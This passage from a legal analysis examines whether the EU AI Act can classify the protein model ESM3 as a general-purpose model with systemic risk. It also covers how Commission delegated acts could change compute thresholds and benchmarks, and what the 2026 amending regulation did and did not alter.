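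Qureshi and colleagues reply that ESM3 is general within biology. It can generate new sequences, predict structures, find sequences that fit a given structure, label a protein's function and improve a design step by step. But this argument is hard to limit, because many specialised models would qualify as general-purpose if variety within one scientific field were enough. A weather model can predict rain, wind, temperature and storms, yet the guidelines list models of weather patterns and physical systems as examples that aren't general-purpose if they can do only a narrow set of tasks.

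A better argument comes from Annex XIII, which mentions biological sequences as an example of a model's inputs and outputs. The annex applies only to general-purpose models, so the legislators apparently thought that such a model could work with biological sequences. But they may have been thinking of a language model that can also read DNA. The mention is therefore evidence that biological ability matters once a model is general-purpose, but only weak evidence that a purely biological model can be general-purpose.

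If the Commission accepted that ESM3 was general-purpose, it would then have to find that the model's capabilities or impact were equivalent to high-impact capabilities. ESM3 can't answer a question in English, so comparing it with chatbots makes no sense. Comparing it with models that have the same type of input and output, which Annex XIII seems to allow, is more promising. Qureshi and colleagues cite peer-reviewed work that presents ESM3 as a frontier model for protein design. However, that work dates from 2024, and they expect the larger versions to do better on harder tasks than the smallest version, which is the one anyone can download. Current tests of the smallest version against the best protein models would be much stronger evidence.

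The evidence of danger has similar gaps. Qureshi and colleagues divide a biological attack into seven steps, from forming the intention to releasing the agent, and judge that ESM3 could make four of them easier. A tool could matter even if it makes each of those steps only slightly easier. To take invented numbers, if each of seven independent steps had a 50% chance of success, the whole attack would succeed 0.8% of the time. Raising four of them to 60% would double that to 1.6%.

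Nobody has shown that ESM3 produces such gains. Qureshi and colleagues based their ratings on the model's documentation and acknowledge that the ratings are subjective and unsupported by measurements. They also cite researchers who think today's biological tools are unlikely to increase the real-world risk. An experiment could address part of this dispute by comparing how well specialists complete harmless design tasks with ESM3, with other software and with neither. The evaluation criterion in Annex XIII allows for this kind of evidence, and without it the Commission would be designating the model on the basis of a plausible argument.

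Designation might also achieve less than its supporters hope. The usual way to reduce this risk is to restrict access to the model, but people who have already downloaded it can keep their copies. If the smallest version has been on the EU market since before August 2025, its provider would have until August 2027 to comply.

Qureshi and colleagues conclude that the Act doesn't appear to regulate ESM3 meaningfully at present. They regard designation as the easiest short-term remedy, preferably with revised guidelines that drop the language criterion or accept generality within one field. They also consider export controls, biosecurity law, and an amendment to the Act that would let the Commission designate dangerous models that aren't general-purpose. The amendment would take longest but be the soundest solution. Test results can strengthen the claim that ESM3 is capable or dangerous, but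 the Act still requires the model to be general-purpose.

### What a delegated act could change

The Commission can also act through general rules rather than individual cases. Under Article 51(3), as the European Commission reproduces it, the Commission "shall adopt" delegated acts on thresholds and benchmarks "when necessary". The word "shall" makes this a duty, whereas under Article 52(4) the Commission "is empowered" to update Annex XIII and may choose not to.

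The duty in Article 51(3) is hard to enforce because it depends on a judgement of necessity and has no deadline. In the 2026 amendments, the legislators required the Commission to adopt delegated acts on overlapping rules for high-risk systems by 2 August 2027, but they did not add a deadline to Article 51(3).

Whether benchmarks could replace compute depends on the difference between amending and supplementing. In EU law, a power to amend allows the Commission to change or remove existing text, while a power to supplement only allows it to add detail. Article 51(3) uses "amend" for the thresholds and "supplement" for benchmarks. Recital 111, in the text that Mishcon de Reya reproduces, also has benchmarks supplement the compute threshold, so the legislators seem to have wanted both. On that reading, some changes are much safer than others:

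| Possible change | Does Article 51(3) allow it? |
|---|---|
| Raise the compute threshold to 10^26 | Yes, if the state of the art justifies it |
| Presume high-impact capabilities above a set benchmark score as well | Probably |
| Abolish the compute presumption and use only benchmarks | Doubtful |
| Classify models by a fixed level of danger, however good the leaders are | Probably not, because Article 3(64) defines the capabilities by comparison |
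| Include models that aren't general-purpose | No |

The Commission could almost replace compute with evaluation while keeping the presumption. It could raise the compute threshold until only a handful of models exceeded it, and use a benchmark score to identify other models with high-impact capabilities. A high threshold would be easier to defend than none because the largest training runs keep growing, though a provider might object that a threshold almost no model reaches no longer reflects the state of the art.

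Parliament and the Council can each block a delegated act but can't rewrite it. Under Article 97, which the European Union restated in the 2026 amendments, they have three months to object, and either can extend that period by another three. If the Commission sent them an act on 1 February 2027, it could enter into force in early May at the earliest, or early August after an extension, unless both institutions confirmed sooner that they wouldn't object.

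These periods fit badly with the six-monthly reviews that Hobbhahn and colleagues recommend. Waiting for objections would take up half of each review period, or all of it if extended, and the Commission would also need time to draft the act and consult experts. An act that named benchmarks and scores could be out of date soon after it took effect. An act that set out a method for choosing benchmarks and a reference model would last longer, but providers would need to know where to find the current scores.

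Annex XIII may be a better place to name particular tests. The Commission can specify and update its criteria by delegated act, subject to the same objection procedure. A benchmark listed there wouldn't trigger any duty automatically, because the Commission would still have to decide about each model. In doing so, it could give less weight to a saturated test. But a company reading the annex wouldn't know in advance whether its model was in the upper tier.

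Parliament or the Council can also revoke the power to adopt these acts at any time, but acts already in force would stay in force. The current five-year period runs until August 2029. The Commission must report on its use of the power at least nine months before then, so it has reason to explain by late 2028 what it has done about benchmarks.

### The 2026 amendments and the public record

The amending regulation did not change the rules on classification. None of the 43 changes to the AI Act listed in its Article 1 alters Articles 51 or 52, Annex XIII, or the provisions on qualified alerts and model evaluations. The regulation did add a requirement that the AI Office receive adequate resources for enforcement, subject to the normal budget procedure. This could matter because the Office would need staff and money to repeat providers' tests.

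The consolidated text of 27 July 2026 still gives 10^25 operations as the threshold, so no delegated act had changed the figure by then. It is weaker evidence that no benchmarks had been added, because the Commission could supplement the article through a separate act without changing its wording.

Article 52(6) requires the Commission to publish a list of general-purpose models with systemic risk and keep it up to date, while protecting trade secrets. The article doesn't require the Commission to publish the test results behind a classification or the arguments it has accepted from providers. The list would omit models whose providers had successfully contested the presumption, as well as models that nobody had notified or tested.
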